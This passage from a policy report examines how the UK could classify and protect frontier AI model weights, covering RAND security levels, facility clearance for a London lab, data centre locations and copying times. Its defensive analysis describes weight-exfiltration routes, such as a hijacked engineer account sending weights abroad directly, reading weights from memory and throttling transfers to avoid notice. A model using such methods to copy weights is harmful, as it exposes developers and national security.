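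On that basis, SL1 and SL2 correspond to OFFICIAL. SL3 falls between OFFICIAL and SECRET, because the government expects threats from insiders and most criminals at OFFICIAL but from some serious organised crime groups only at SECRET. SL4 corresponds closely to SECRET, because an SL4 system should stop the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies but may not stop their highest-priority ones, and the government accepts much the same risk at SECRET. SL5 corresponds to TOP SECRET.

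Matching by harm is harder because RAND did not say how dangerous a model must be to need a given level. The official has to apply the Cabinet Office's test to the model itself. If a model is no better than those anyone can download, its theft would do little damage and OFFICIAL is enough. The theft of a valuable commercial model with no unusually dangerous abilities would mostly hurt its owner, which suggests OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. A model that could help a hostile state shut down the power grid meets the test for SECRET.

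TOP SECRET is plausible for a model that can do most AI research by itself. Thiergart and colleagues give such a model as a primary use case for SL5. A state that stole it could use it to build better models, and the Cabinet Office counts long-term damage to the economy as a TOP SECRET harm. But the definition also requires the information to support or inform national security directly. A company's general-purpose model might not do that, even if its theft would be disastrous, so officials could reasonably disagree about the classification.

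Comparing controls gives a third answer. For SL3, RAND cites NIST SP 800-171, an American standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. For SL4, it cites FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for unclassified government data in commercial clouds. Both standards suggest OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, although RAND's other SL4 measures, such as isolated storage and a ban on personal devices nearby, look more like those used for SECRET.

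For SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, the most restricted American intelligence. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a detailed list of measures, starts one step lower. It takes the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that handle Secret information and adds new controls.

The table combines the three comparisons. The entries in its harm column are judgements, because they depend on assumptions about what kind of model a lab would protect at each level.

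| RAND level | Match by attacker | Match by harm if stolen | Match by controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OFFICIAL | OFFICIAL: a model no better than free alternatives | OFFICIAL |
| SL2 | OFFICIAL | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE: a commercial model that open models will soon match | OFFICIAL |
| SL3 | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or SECRET | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE: a leading commercial model without unusually dangerous abilities | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
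| SL4 | SECRET | SECRET: a model that could help a state disable infrastructure | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE by the standard RAND cites; nearer SECRET by its isolation measures |
| SL5 | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET, arguably: a model that can do most AI research | SECRET or TOP SECRET, depending on which SL5 document the lab follows |

### When harm and daily use point to different tiers

The comparisons give fairly similar classifications for ordinary models but different ones for dangerous models, where the choice matters most. Suppose the theft of a model would do enough harm to justify TOP SECRET, but thousands of the lab's staff use the model every day and millions of customers reach it over the internet. At TOP SECRET, everyone with regular, uncontrolled access would need Developed Vetting. Even at SECRET, the government tightly restricts any exchange of information with systems outside the tier.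 Of the three tiers, only OFFICIAL allows such a service.

Officials can remove part of the conflict by classifying the weights separately from the model's answers. A customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet receives text without accessing the weights. Most lab staff don't need to copy the weights either, and RAND recommends giving them restricted interfaces that let them work with a model without reading its weights freely. The weights could then stay inside a SECRET enclosure while the answers passed out through a controlled gateway.

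Governments already use such gateways, called cross-domain solutions, to move information between systems of different tiers. The UK government says its research programme may explore adapting them to AI. A frontier model would send far more traffic through a gateway than a ministry does, and its outputs would reveal information about the model. A rival can train its own model to imitate those outputs, a technique called "distillation" that RAND lists as a method of theft.

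The top security levels don't yet include a safe way to serve a model to the public. In 2024 RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The 2026 draft standard covers development, training and internal use on an isolated network, so it doesn't provide for customer access. For now, a lab could apply something like SECRET or TOP SECRET only to a model it uses internally. If the lab later sold public access to that model, it would have to relax the protection even though theft of the weights would be about as harmful.

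Isolating model weights has drawbacks even for a lab with no customers. Some specialists RAND interviewed insisted that at most a few dozen people should be authorised to access a lab's weights. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

### Why a lab cannot simply stamp its weights SECRET

The classification policy is administrative and has no statute of its own. It applies to information that people create, process, send or receive in their work for the government, and to material that others entrust to the government. A lab that trains a model for its own business does neither, so marking its files SECRET would not bring them under the policy.

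Marking model weights with a security classification would not in itself make leaking them a crime. Most offences under the Official Secrets Act 1989 depend on who disclosed the information, what it was about and whether the disclosure caused or was likely to cause damage. Officials also could not impose a classification on the lab's files, because the classification policy lets only the originating organisation change one.

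If a lab gave AISI a copy of its weights for testing, AISI would have to protect that copy under the policy and might well treat it as SECRET. But the identical file on the lab's own servers would have no classification unless a government contract covered it.

Britain has no general rule that makes private research secret from the outset, but the government has narrower powers over particular kinds of knowledge. Under one of these, it can issue a secrecy direction to stop publication of a patent application containing material that could harm national security. 3PB, a barristers' chambers, notes that such directions leave ownership with the inventor but can suspend or restrict commercial use. Labs can keep weights secret without applying for a patent, so they would rarely trigger this power.

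Export controls might also apply. In 3PB's reading, an AI model falls under the rules on technology only if it contains or conveys the technical information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. That might cover a model trained on missile designs, but it is much less clear that it would cover a general assistant.

The civil nuclear industry is the main exception. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 defines sensitive nuclear information to include anything "capable of use in connection with" uranium enrichment. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2024) explains that regulations require nuclear companies to protect such information to a standard that ONR approves. Parliament has therefore been willing to impose classification on private firms, but doing so required a law that named the subject.

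### One unreleased model, four assets

Suppose a London lab has trained a model and decided not to release it because, in tests, it found ways to shut down power station control systems. The model cannot yet do AI research unaided. AISI has also tested it and written a report. The lab's security chief wants to classify the weights, the training code, AISI's report and the researchers' chat log.

The weights meet the harm test for SECRET, since a thief could use them to do serious damage to infrastructure. The model learned mostly from public web pages, which nobody would classify, but under *Guidance 1.5*, combined data may deserve a higher tier than its parts when the combination creates something new. The weights also attract foreign intelligence services, so the lab should aim for SL4 now and begin the building work that SL5 would need. Meeting the harm test does not give the lab's own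 copy a formal classification.

Protecting the training code is less urgent, though the code may stay valuable for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights are useful at once, while a stolen method helps only a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but who could then use it in one model after another. Most of the code is ordinary engineering that many staff need every day, and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE suits it. The lab should move the few files that contain its most important methods to a restricted store and protect them as if they were SECRET. On RAND's scale for research secrets, that means level 3 for most of the code and level 4 for those files. The lab still has to protect the weights, because someone who has them can work out some of the methods behind them.

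The evaluation report is the only one of the four that already has to carry a classification, because AISI wrote it as government work. If it explains step by step how the model shut down a particular type of power station, it should be SECRET, the classification ONR gives to assessments of exploitable weaknesses at the most sensitive nuclear sites. A version that gives only test scores could be OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with the existing COMMERCIAL label to show that it contains a company's confidential information. AISI could not send the full version to the lab's office unless the office had a site clearance, even though the lab owns the model.

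The chat log is the hardest to classify because nearly all of it concerns software bugs, failed experiments and meeting times, but two sentences might describe the technique that made the model work. Participants in RAND's 2025 workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Under *Guidance 1.5*, a system that holds material from several tiers must meet the requirements of the highest, so a single SECRET message would require the whole chat system to meet the SECRET requirements. It is easier to keep the log at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, forbid staff to discuss the key methods there, and give the people who need those methods a separate, protected channel.

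| Asset | Formal classification now | Tier the harm test suggests | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None for the lab's copy | SECRET | SL4, preparing for SL5 |
| Training code | None | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE; SECRET for the key methods | Research secrets level 3; level 4 for the key methods |
| AISI's evaluation report | Whatever AISI assigns | SECRET in full; OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE with scores only | Outside the scale |
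| Research chat log | None | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, if staff keep the key methods out of it | Research secrets level 3 |

### A separate marking for weights

Parliament could copy a marking from the nuclear industry. Sensitive nuclear information (SNI) is usually marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE:SNI. The SNI suffix means companies must encrypt the information with suitably assured products and report any loss to the Office for Nuclear Regulation within 24 hours. The most dangerous material is marked SECRET and doesn't need the suffix. An equivalent for AI might be OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE:WEIGHTS, with SECRET reserved for models that could do serious damage to the country.

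A separate marking for model weights would let the government write rules that suit them. The minimum controls for SECRET cover photocopiers, double envelopes and sealed containers as well as computers, but they do not limit how fast data may leave a server. RAND and the SL5 Task Force consider such a limit important for protecting very large files. A separate marking could require one, along with a record of every copy of the weights. The lab would also not have to seek a Security Check for every engineer who works on an ordinary commercial model.

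Officials and defence contractors already understand the existing tiers, and the government has agreements with other countries that recognise each other's tiers. Foreign governments would have no equivalent for a new British marking, which is a serious drawback when most of the companies concerned are American. A new marking also would not change which attackers a tier is designed to resist. If the weights stayed at OFFICIAL, the government would still be accepting that a foreign intelligence service might gain access to them, unless the new rules went well beyond the usual protection for that tier.

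Classifying weights as SECRET or TOP SECRET would also complicate access for foreign nationals. At those tiers, an author may add a restriction such as UK EYES ONLY, which bars foreign nationals whatever clearance they hold. Marking a lab's weights this way would exclude its American parent company. UK/US EYES ONLY would admit American staff but still exclude a French or Indian researcher who had helped to train the model.

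On balance, the separate marking is the better choice for weights that a lab owns, provided that Parliament gives it legal force and its rules follow RAND's levels. The ordinary tiers should continue to cover AISI's reports and any copies of the weights that the government holds. The marking would achieve little on its own. RAND later studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that a working regime also needs a capable institution to run it, compliance checks and a means of enforcement.

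A marking for weights would also need an early review date, because a closed model's lead over open ones may last only months, whereas nuclear secrets can stay dangerous for decades. If anyone can download an equally capable model, there is little reason to keep paying to protect the lab's weights.

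## Getting a London office cleared to hold SECRET material

Protecting a lab's own weights would probably need a new law, but the government can already clear a lab's office to hold government secrets. Suppose the Ministry of Defence hires a London lab to find flaws in a military logistics system. The ministry classifies the list of unfixed flaws as SECRET, and the lab's engineers want to study it in their own office. The office has several open floors in central London and a steady flow of visitors. Its staff are of many nationalities, and nearly all of them work on laptops.

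The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) sets out the process for defence contracts. Numbers in brackets below refer to its paragraphs. The ministry's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a running list of notices to contractors, still included the notice on this policy on 2 December 2026. Other departments must accredit their own suppliers (3.1) and might run the process differently.

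The public cannot look up whether a lab already has a clearance. The ministry treats that fact as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and a cleared company may disclose it only to government staff and other cleared suppliers (4.2).

### From contract to clearance

The ministry can discuss the work with the lab before anyone inspects the office. It may show SECRET papers to vetted engineers on the ministry's own premises but may not send any to the lab (10.2). If the lab needs them at its office to prepare a bid, ISAC can grant a provisional clearance after checking the company and, if the ministry asks, the premises (11.1–11.4). Otherwise the lab can bid without a provisional clearance, but the ministry cannot award the contract until the office has a full clearance (12.1). The Ministry of Defence's older *Contractual Process* (2018) was stricter and required a company to have at least provisional status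 before it received an invitation to tender.

ISAC charges nothing for the clearance, but the lab pays for any building work (7.1). The ministry should describe the necessary controls early enough for the lab to include their cost in its bid (11.7). The lab still takes a risk, because ISAC can refuse the clearance and may be unable to explain why (12.4).

The security aspects letter comes with the invitation to tender or the contract, and the lab must sign for it before work begins. The Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) asks officials to identify the classified parts in as much detail as possible. Its example is a radio transmitter that is itself unclassified but uses a SECRET frequency. Similarly, the letter for the logistics contract could leave the lab's general model unclassified but classify the flaw list and any answer that describes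 a flaw. It should also cover the prompts, the logs and any weights that engineers trained on the list.

The ministry must review the letter at least once a year and at every contract amendment. AI projects change faster than that, so the lab should ask for a review whenever it replaces the model or starts keeping a new kind of record. The lab may also challenge a classification without harming its position with the ministry.

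The lab then fills in a company questionnaire, the Government Industry Security Assurance form. According to the *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance Guide* (2021) from the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), the form covers the company's addresses, owners, contracts, directors and security staff. Anyone with a vote on the board counts as a director, including non-executives. An office holder must sign the declaration, and the security controller may not. ISAC uses the answers to start checks with other organisations on the company's competence and reliability (12.2). The lab must also obtain IPSA, the separate approval of how it manages vetted staff (5.1).

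The policy requires the lab to fill several posts. A board-level contact takes responsibility for security, and a facility security controller runs it from day to day. A personnel security controller, who can also be the facility security controller, decides which employees to put forward for vetting. Holders of these posts must be British or dual British nationals and pass vetting (9.1–9.3). The lab also needs a cyber security officer, for whom the policy sets no nationality condition (9.4).

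The Ministry of Defence's *Security Requirements for List X Contractors* (2014) required the board contact and the controller to be British nationals. The current policy explicitly accepts dual nationals, "subject to any restrictions", which helps an employer with international staff. A lab's global head of security in California could not be the controller without British nationality, and would struggle to run a London site from there even with it.

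An ISAC adviser then visits to review the site's physical security, management and procedures, and lists what the lab must improve (12.3). When the lab has made the changes, ISAC confirms the clearance in writing and informs the local police Special Branch and counter-terrorism security advisers (12.4). After the contract is signed, but before any SECRET work starts, the adviser returns to brief the board contact and controller and assess the risks. This visit can lead to further requirements, such as structural alterations, barriers, access controls or detection systems (13.1).

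The published policy does not specify a type of alarm, a grade of lock or a police response time. Suppliers can choose their own arrangements as long as these meet the baseline in the UK government's *GovS 007* (2021), and cleared companies get the supplementary documents through a restricted website (17.4, 19.1). A lab will therefore find it difficult to estimate the cost before it has a sponsor.

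The computers need their own approval, because the UK government's *Working at SECRET* guidance allows SECRET work only on approved systems. For new projects, the Ministry of Defence has adopted an approach called Secure by Design, which its *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023) applies from a system's definition to its disposal.

The lab's usual model runs on an unapproved network, so the lab would have to install a copy on an approved system, or its engineers would have to study the flaws without their best tool. Putting that system in the London office would bring valuable weights into the city centre, on servers that might not fit in a safe. When classified hardware is too large for an approved container, the lab must assess the risk separately with the ministry.

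### Running a cleared office

The rules that affect daily work are spread over several documents. The Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026) contains the rules on sharing work with other companies.

| Subject | Requirement | Source and paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | At least half the board, or half of a UK management board, must live in the UK and be British or dual British nationals. If the split is exactly half, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. | FSC policy, 8.4 |
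| Alarms | No fixed specification; the adviser may require detection systems after a risk assessment. | FSC policy, 13.1 |
| Storage | NPSA-approved equipment for papers, and a register entry for any paper kept longer than five days. Hardware goes in an approved container if it fits. | *Working at SECRET*, table of behaviours; security aspects notice, 15 |
| Visitors | Access to classified material only with a need to know, the right clearance and prior release approval. | FSC policy, 22.1 |
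| Home working | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE with the controller's approval. SECRET rarely, and only with the ISAC adviser's prior written consent. | FSC policy, 21.1 |
| Subcontractors | Any UK site that receives SECRET material needs a full clearance; provisional status is not enough. An overseas site needs a clearance and the ministry's approval. | Subcontracting notice, 17 and 33 |
| Incidents | An immediate report to the contracting authority and the ministry's defence industry warning point, then an investigation and an impact analysis. | FSC policy, 17.7 |

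The open floors would be unsuitable for SECRET work, because staff may not do it where many outside visitors or uncleared colleagues pass by. Staff must also hold conversations about it where nobody can overhear. Phones and smart watches must stay outside the room unless the organisation has assessed the risk and allowed them. A company laptop also has a microphone and a camera, so the controller would be wise to exclude it too.

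Customers can still come for demonstrations and journalists for interviews with little difficulty if they stay in unclassified areas. If a visit might disclose classified material, the controller needs approval from both the ministry and ISAC (22.4). Fire and health inspectors have a legal right to enter, so the lab should plan to escort them and cover or lock away anything secret (23.2).

Colleagues from the American parent count as overseas visitors. If one of them needed to see the flaw list, the request would go through the US embassy to the Ministry of Defence's International Visits Control Office, which asks for 20 working days' notice, or ten in an emergency. A lab used to flying in specialists at a day's notice would have to plan these visits weeks ahead.

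The 2014 rules let a site have "un-cleared visitor areas", which foreign guests could visit without this procedure. The site had to separate those areas from the secure ones, and guests could not pass through a secure area to reach them. The current policy has no section on such areas and instead places a general duty on the site to keep visitors away from anything they are not allowed to see. The old criteria are still a sensible guide for an architect.

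In 2014 the ministry already restricted SECRET work at home to rare cases with written consent. The 2014 document also described home inspections, approved containers and monthly checks of papers, while the current policy refers suppliers to a separate notice. Under both, an engineer on the logistics project would normally have to come into the office.

Each additional company that receives SECRET material adds another site to clear. If the lab wanted to put the flaw list in a British cloud provider's data centre, that building would need its own full clearance. If the British subsidiary signs the contract, its parent company is also a third party, because the notice applies to any company with no direct relationship with the ministry on the programme. The lab would then need permission to send its parent even an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE document from the project.

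The duty to report incidents covers the government's classified material. If a spy stole the lab's commercial weights from the next room, the FSC policy would require a report only if the theft also put classified material at risk or the security aspects letter covered the weights.

When the contract ends and the lab no longer needs to hold classified material, the ministry must ensure that the material is removed or destroyed and tell ISAC that the classified work has finished (13.5). techUK's *List X Facility Security Clearance Guidance*, a trade association's summary of earlier rules, says that the clearance then becomes inactive, but that a company could reactivate it within a year if its structure and premises had not materially changed. The clearance depends on the government's need, even if the lab's models have become more valuable since the contract began.

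### The whole building or one locked suite

A company with two London offices may need two clearances (1.2). Dstl, the defence ministry's science and technology laboratory, likewise sponsors a clearance for the site where the supplier will do the work. The policy allows a company to use only part of its premises for classified work, provided that uncleared visitors stay in the rest (22.1).

The lab could prepare every floor for SECRET work or build one locked suite with its own access control, approved storage and approved computers.

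| | Every floor | One locked suite |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | Government material anywhere in the building; the lab's own papers and conversations as a side effect | Government material in the suite |
| Disrupts | Hiring, visits, phones, laptops and hybrid working for everyone | The project team, who must move between two sets of computers |
| Leaves out | Data centres, homes and other offices | All of those, plus almost all of the lab's own research |
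| Suits | A site that does mostly government work | A commercial lab with one or two SECRET contracts |

Preparing every floor has one advantage for a frontier lab. The ministry says suppliers can also use its baseline controls to protect their own technology and expertise (17.2). Stricter door controls and visitor checks would make it harder for a stranger to photograph a whiteboard or overhear a training method. They would do much less to protect model weights in a distant data centre, which a thief may be able to copy without coming to London.

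Clearing the office to hold SECRET material would have serious drawbacks for the lab. Uncleared employees could not move freely around areas where colleagues were working on SECRET material, and many foreign researchers might have no prospect of clearance in time. The lab could lose people whose expertise protects its models more than any lock does. If it rented only some floors, it would also depend on a landlord who controlled the reception, lifts and cleaning contract.

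The suite is the better choice for the logistics contract, as long as nobody presents it as protection for the lab. The lab could then voluntarily extend some of the same controls to the rest of the office, such as escorting visitors, keeping them off the research floors and holding sensitive discussions in closed rooms, without vetting everyone or banning phones throughout the building.

The ministry's standard contract conditions might extend the government's reach beyond the suite, because they require defence suppliers to have certain privately funded defence projects graded by the ministry's security staff. These projects include equipment of defence importance developed without information from defence contracts. The rule probably doesn't cover a general assistant, which is not a defence project, but it might cover a model that the lab trained at its own expense to find weaknesses in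 weapons. If the ministry graded such a model OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above, the lab would need approval before agreeing to sell or release it to a foreign entity, which could include the lab's parent company. Before signing, the lab should ask the ministry which of its projects the rule covers.

### What an American parent changes

A British subsidiary is the natural applicant, because the supplier must be registered with Companies House (8.3). It must declare its owners, including anyone with more than a fifth of its shares or loan capital, and give details of its directors. If the lab joins as a subcontractor, the application form also covers directors' birthplaces, present and past nationalities, and addresses over the previous five years.

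These questions may not reveal everyone with influence. If an American company owns all the shares in the London subsidiary, a foreign investment fund that owns a quarter of the American company might not appear among the subsidiary's shareholders. ISAC still has good reason to ask about the fund, because the policy covers both direct and indirect power over a supplier.

The policy treats a supplier as under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power, "whether exercised or not", to direct its affairs in a way that may harm British national security (15.4). An American parent can direct its London subsidiary, so ISAC has to judge whether that power could be used against British interests. It considers any evidence of espionage against the UK, any record of unauthorised technology transfer, the sensitivity of the material, and the extent of the foreign ownership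 and influence.

Suppose two labs have identical offices and hold the same material, but one is wholly owned by an American company and the other by a company from a state that spies on Britain. The second would pose a much greater risk of espionage and probably of technology transfer, and ISAC would probably refuse it however many British directors it appointed. Officials would still have to assess the American owner, because the policy neither lists approved countries nor caps foreign shareholdings, but in most cases they could probably approve the lab with the standard safeguards.

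American ownership matters more when the material is marked UK EYES ONLY, because the lab must then keep it from its own parent.

The main safeguard is that British residents and nationals must make up at least half the board. The ministry can ask for a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or the site must hold a particularly large amount of classified material (8.4). The rule allows a "UK Management Board" instead of the board of directors, so an American-owned lab might be able to comply without changing its main board. The contract must also contain security measures against foreign influence (15.1).

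British directors give limited protection, because a company that owns all the shares in a subsidiary can normally replace its directors. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the US agency that oversees cleared contractors, describes a stronger option called a proxy agreement, under which three government-approved American citizens sit on the board and vote the foreign owner's shares. The British policy does not set out an equivalent, but it does require ISAC to satisfy itself that the owner cannot exert influence (15.3). ISAC could therefore ask for more than the minimum, such as a written promise that the parent will not ask for project files or overrule the controller on access to the suite.

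Administrative access deserves as much attention as shareholdings. A large American parent company may manage door passes, cameras and staff accounts from its headquarters. If an administrator in California can issue a pass that opens the London suite, the parent company can get in regardless of the directors' nationality. The lab should put the suite's doors and computers under separate local control.

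After approval, the lab must report changes of ownership, including any foreign acquisition that brings a holding to 5% or more, and any change to the board (16.1). It must also report any appointment of a non-British or dual national to a post with influence over who works on classified projects. A lab with many research managers from abroad could have to file these reports often. Changes to the ownership or executive board trigger a repeat of the original checks (12.5).

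A clearance also makes the company a "critical supplier to government" under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (6.5), so officials would have another reason to examine a takeover, even if the buyer argued that the lab's models fell outside the Act's definition of AI.

### Ways a clearance can fail

The most likely failure is that the suite meets every requirement but engineers do the valuable work outside it. The approved computers may be slow and run an old model, while the engineers' laptops have the latest one. An engineer could read a SECRET document in the suite about a flaw, then return to their desk and ask the ordinary model about "a similar problem", which would leak the secret even though the document never left the room.

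An inspector could detect this by comparing the suite's entry log with the hours charged to the contract. If four engineers billed 400 hours in a month and spent 30 in the suite, they did most of the work elsewhere. Some of it may have been legitimate unclassified programming, so the inspector would next search the ordinary chat system for project names and technical details. The ministry's conditions for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work let its representatives inspect a supplier's processes and facilities to check compliance, although a lab might dispute how far that extends into its commercial systems.

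Other failures leave different traces:

- The security aspects letter covers the original flaw list but not the weights that engineers later trained on it. Comparing the letter with the files on the approved system would expose the gap.
- The controller has the title but no authority. Emails about the last few exceptions would show whether the controller decided them or a manager in America did.
- Staff take phones into the suite because the lockers are inconvenient. An unannounced visit would reveal more than a written policy, as would a row of empty lockers during a meeting.
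- Reception lets conference guests wander onto research floors. The inspector can walk the route from the entrance and compare the visitor book with the pass records.
- The contract has finished, but papers or disks remain. The document register will list items with no current contract to justify them.
- A recruiter mentions the clearance to attract applicants, which the policy forbids in any advertisement (20.2). A search of the lab's job advertisements would find it.

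ISAC repeats its assurance visits every two years at sites that hold material up to SECRET, and every year at sites that hold TOP SECRET material (12.5). In two years a frontier lab could replace its main model several times and rearrange most of its teams. The sponsor should ask the controller for entry logs and an updated list of classified files every few months, and write this requirement into the contract.

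## Where the weights and computers are, and what a UK clearance cannot reach

A site clearance covers named premises in the UK, but a lab keeps its weights in data centres, which may be on another continent. An ISAC adviser could therefore inspect a lab's entire London office without seeing a computer that holds its best model. What a clearance would protect depends on where each lab trains its models, stores their weights and runs the models for customers. The labs publish little about this, partly for sensible security reasons.

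| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it trains its newest models | Not public | Not public for each model; its largest announced sites are in the United States | Not public |
| Where it stores the weights | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Where it runs each model for customers | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| British data centre | Google's site at Waltham Cross, open since 2025 | Stargate UK, paused since April 2026 | None named in its memorandum with the government |
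| Whether London staff can copy weights | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### What the labs have announced

Google opened its Waltham Cross data centre, just north of London, in September 2025. Google (2025) said the site would help meet demand for services such as Cloud, Workspace, Search and Maps. These are services for customers, so the announcement is not evidence that Google trains frontier models there. Google's *Our new Waltham Cross data center* (2025) describes the site as part of a £5 billion investment that also covers Google DeepMind's research, but that research could still run on servers elsewhere.

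But any data centre that runs a model needs a copy of its weights. If Google uses its Waltham Cross data centre to answer customers' questions with Gemini, its main family of models, then Gemini's weights are already in Hertfordshire and a thief could look for them there. Google publishes the locations of its data centres, but an address does not reveal which models are inside.

OpenAI planned to run its models on computers in Britain, then suspended the plan. In September 2025 it announced Stargate UK with Nvidia, the chipmaker, and Nscale, a British data centre company. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) described up to 8,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and perhaps 31,000 later. The GPUs would run OpenAI's models for work that must stay under British jurisdiction, including public services, finance and national security.

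In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project until conditions such as "regulation and the cost of energy" improved, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI gave no date for resuming. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, July 2026) describes a newspaper investigation which found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project.

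Even at full size, Stargate UK would have been small by American standards. Its 31,000 GPUs would have drawn about 62 megawatts, based on a rough estimate of 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking. OpenAI's complex at Abilene, Texas, is designed for 1,200 megawatts, and another 5,500 megawatts are planned elsewhere in the United States, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*. Yet TechRound quotes OpenAI as calling London its largest international research hub. OpenAI's researchers there presumably do much of their work on computers abroad.

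Anthropic has rented much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so its weights may be in buildings that another company owns and staffs. An official who wanted to inspect them would need that company's cooperation as well as Anthropic's.

### Data centres planned in Britain

Britain has about 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) of data centre capacity for all purposes. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), reports a government estimate that the country will need about 6 gigawatts by 2030. The Abilene complex would draw more than half as much power as all the data centres now in Britain combined.

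The government hopes to attract large data centres to its AI Growth Zones, where they will get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. It has designated five zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire. Each is supposed to be able to support more than 500 megawatts, which would be enough to make training in Britain realistic.

Most of that capacity does not exist yet. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* finds that the programme's headline figures, £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, are mainly commitments and forecasts. Lanarkshire is further along than most, with £300 million of finance to expand an existing data centre and build a second. The evidence for investment in the North East zone, which includes one of OpenAI's proposed sites, is weaker. Ministers said the zone could attract up to £20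 billion, but *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT later described this figure as an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply.

Electricity supply is the main obstacle. Nscale's planned AI supercomputer at Loughton, north-east of London, would start at 50 megawatts and might grow to 90, but it may have to wait until the 2030s for enough electricity (Euronews, 2026, *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s*). Microsoft has withdrawn from an agreement to lease capacity there, although Nscale says it remains committed to the site (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*).

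*Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) cites figures from Ofgem, the energy regulator, showing about 315 data centre projects in the queue for grid connections. Their requests total 73 gigawatts, and 40 of the projects are requesting 500 megawatts or more each. Developers may be able to avoid the queue by building beside a power station, as Drax proposes to do with a £20 billion AI data centre at Britain's largest power station. In November, a House of Lords committee opened an inquiry into whether the country can build enough computing capacity.

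Officials should therefore plan for most frontier weights to stay abroad for the next few years.

### Three ways London staff might reach the weights

If the weights are in an American data centre, a London office with access to them is one way to reach them. ISAC can make the office harder to enter, but a thief who takes over an engineer's account may be able to use it from a hotel room. How much the thief could take depends on what the lab lets that account do, which may differ between teams in the same office.

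An inspector can check the most when the weights are in Britain. They could visit the data centre, compare its servers and disks with the lab's register, and see what happens to disks that fail. They could also find out who holds the encryption keys, and whether administrators in California can log in and copy the files. Clearing the lab's London office would not give anyone authority to make these checks at a separate site.

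A thief could still bribe a technician at the British data centre or steal an administrator's password, but it might be easier to steal a copy of the model abroad. A lab with customers around the world probably runs the same model in several countries, so excellent security at one site may just lead the thief to target a weaker one.

Suppose instead that the weights are in Texas and a dozen London engineers can copy them, perhaps because they prepare new models for release. The inspector can ask for a list of those engineers and check whether each copy needs a second person's approval. The inspector would learn more from a test in which the lab creates a dummy file as large as the real weights, protects it the same way, and asks one of the engineers to send it to an outside server. The inspector would see whether anything blocked the transfer and how long it took someone to call about it.

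With this arrangement, a thief using the engineer's account could make the servers in Texas send the complete model weights directly to a computer in a third country, without passing them through London. The British inspector would find only a short command in the London office's network traffic. The full record would be in Texas, and the inspector would depend on the lab's American staff to hand it over unaltered.

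In the safest of the three arrangements, London staff can run a model held abroad but cannot read its files. They send questions or test data and receive the results. The inspector can try to open the weight files from several London accounts to confirm that access is denied. The inspector should also ask whether researchers can run their own programs on the machines that hold the weights, because a program that can read the weights in memory might write them into its results, allowing the researcher to copy the model.

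This restriction suits staff who use a model for writing or programming. It is harder on researchers who change models or study their internal workings, and Google DeepMind has many of them in London. The lab could give them approved tools that return specific measurements and require a colleague's review for anything else, though some experiments would take longer.

A thief with access to a run-only account could still imitate the model by distillation, or use it directly. If the model is unreleased and unusually good at breaking into networks, a few days of access might be enough to attack a ministry without stealing the weights. The inspector should therefore check that the lab watches for unusual requests as well as large downloads.

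### How long it takes to copy a model

The case for the physical limit on outbound data that RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend rests on simple arithmetic. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the copying time:

- At 1 gigabit per second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
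- At 10 megabits per second: 16 trillion ÷ 10 million = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

At the higher speed, a thief could finish the transfer overnight, before the office opened. The transfer would fill the connection for more than two weeks at the lower speed, and other users would probably complain. To avoid attention, the thief might use only a tenth of that capacity, but the theft would then take about six months, and open models might have caught up by the time it finished.

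The same limit does almost nothing to protect smaller files.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| Training code | 100 megabytes | Under a second | 80 seconds |
| A written description of a key method | 5 kilobytes | Almost instant | Almost instant |

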